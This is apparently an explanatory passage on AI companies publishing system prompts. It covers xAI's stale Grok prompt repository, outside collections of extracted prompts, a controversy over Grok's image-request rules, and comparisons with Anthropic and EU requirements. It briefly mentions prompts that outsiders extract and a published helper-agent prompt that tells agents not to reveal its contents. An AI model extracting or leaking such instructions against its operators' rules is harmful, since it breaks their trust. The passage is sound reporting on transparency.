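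xAI appears to have stopped updating the repository. A September 2026 listing of xAI's GitHub projects gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, although the company had updated most of its other projects during 2026. The repository had 66 open issues and 27 open pull requests. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on the project, likewise put the last change about six months before May 2026.

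By April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection maintained by outsiders, included a prompt for Grok 4.2, which it described as xAI's latest model. Unless xAI is running its newer models on unchanged prompts from 2025, its own repository is out of date, and readers who want the current text have to rely on what outsiders can extract, much as they did before May 2025.

DiResta's prediction was partly right. Updates to the repository continued for four months after the embarrassment of July, so they did not end quickly, and no particular scandal explains why they stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in August that Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, also appeared not to have updated any articles since 24 April, and that nobody had announced the halt.

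xAI has not given up publishing prompts altogether. In July 2026 it released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the main system prompt. Willison (2026) noticed that the prompt for the tool's helper agents, now public, oddly tells them not to reveal its contents. Useful as this is to programmers, it doesn't show what the reply bot on X receives.

In January 2026 the published prompts themselves caused a controversy. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined the safety rules in xAI's repository, last updated two months earlier. The rules ban help with sexual material involving children as their highest priority. But they also require Grok to "assume good intent" when users request images of young women, and not to treat the word "girl" as necessarily meaning someone underage. Publication let reporters quote and criticize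 the rule, which is much of what its supporters had hoped for. The September listing shows no later update, so publication didn't lead xAI to revise the posted text.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed none for their leading systems. Meta and DeepSeek had released model weights, as the institute had noted in July, so people who run those models themselves can write their own prompts. Releasing weights does not disclose the prompts used in the companies' own chatbots. The institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the "full text" of its prompts, which was generous given what had happened in July.

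By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems. xAI hadn't updated its repository for five months, which may be why he left xAI out. Anthropic has posted prompts for Claude's website and apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes. The published prompts omit the descriptions of some tools the model can use and don't cover the version developers build into their own products.

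Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the code does not by itself make the prompt public.
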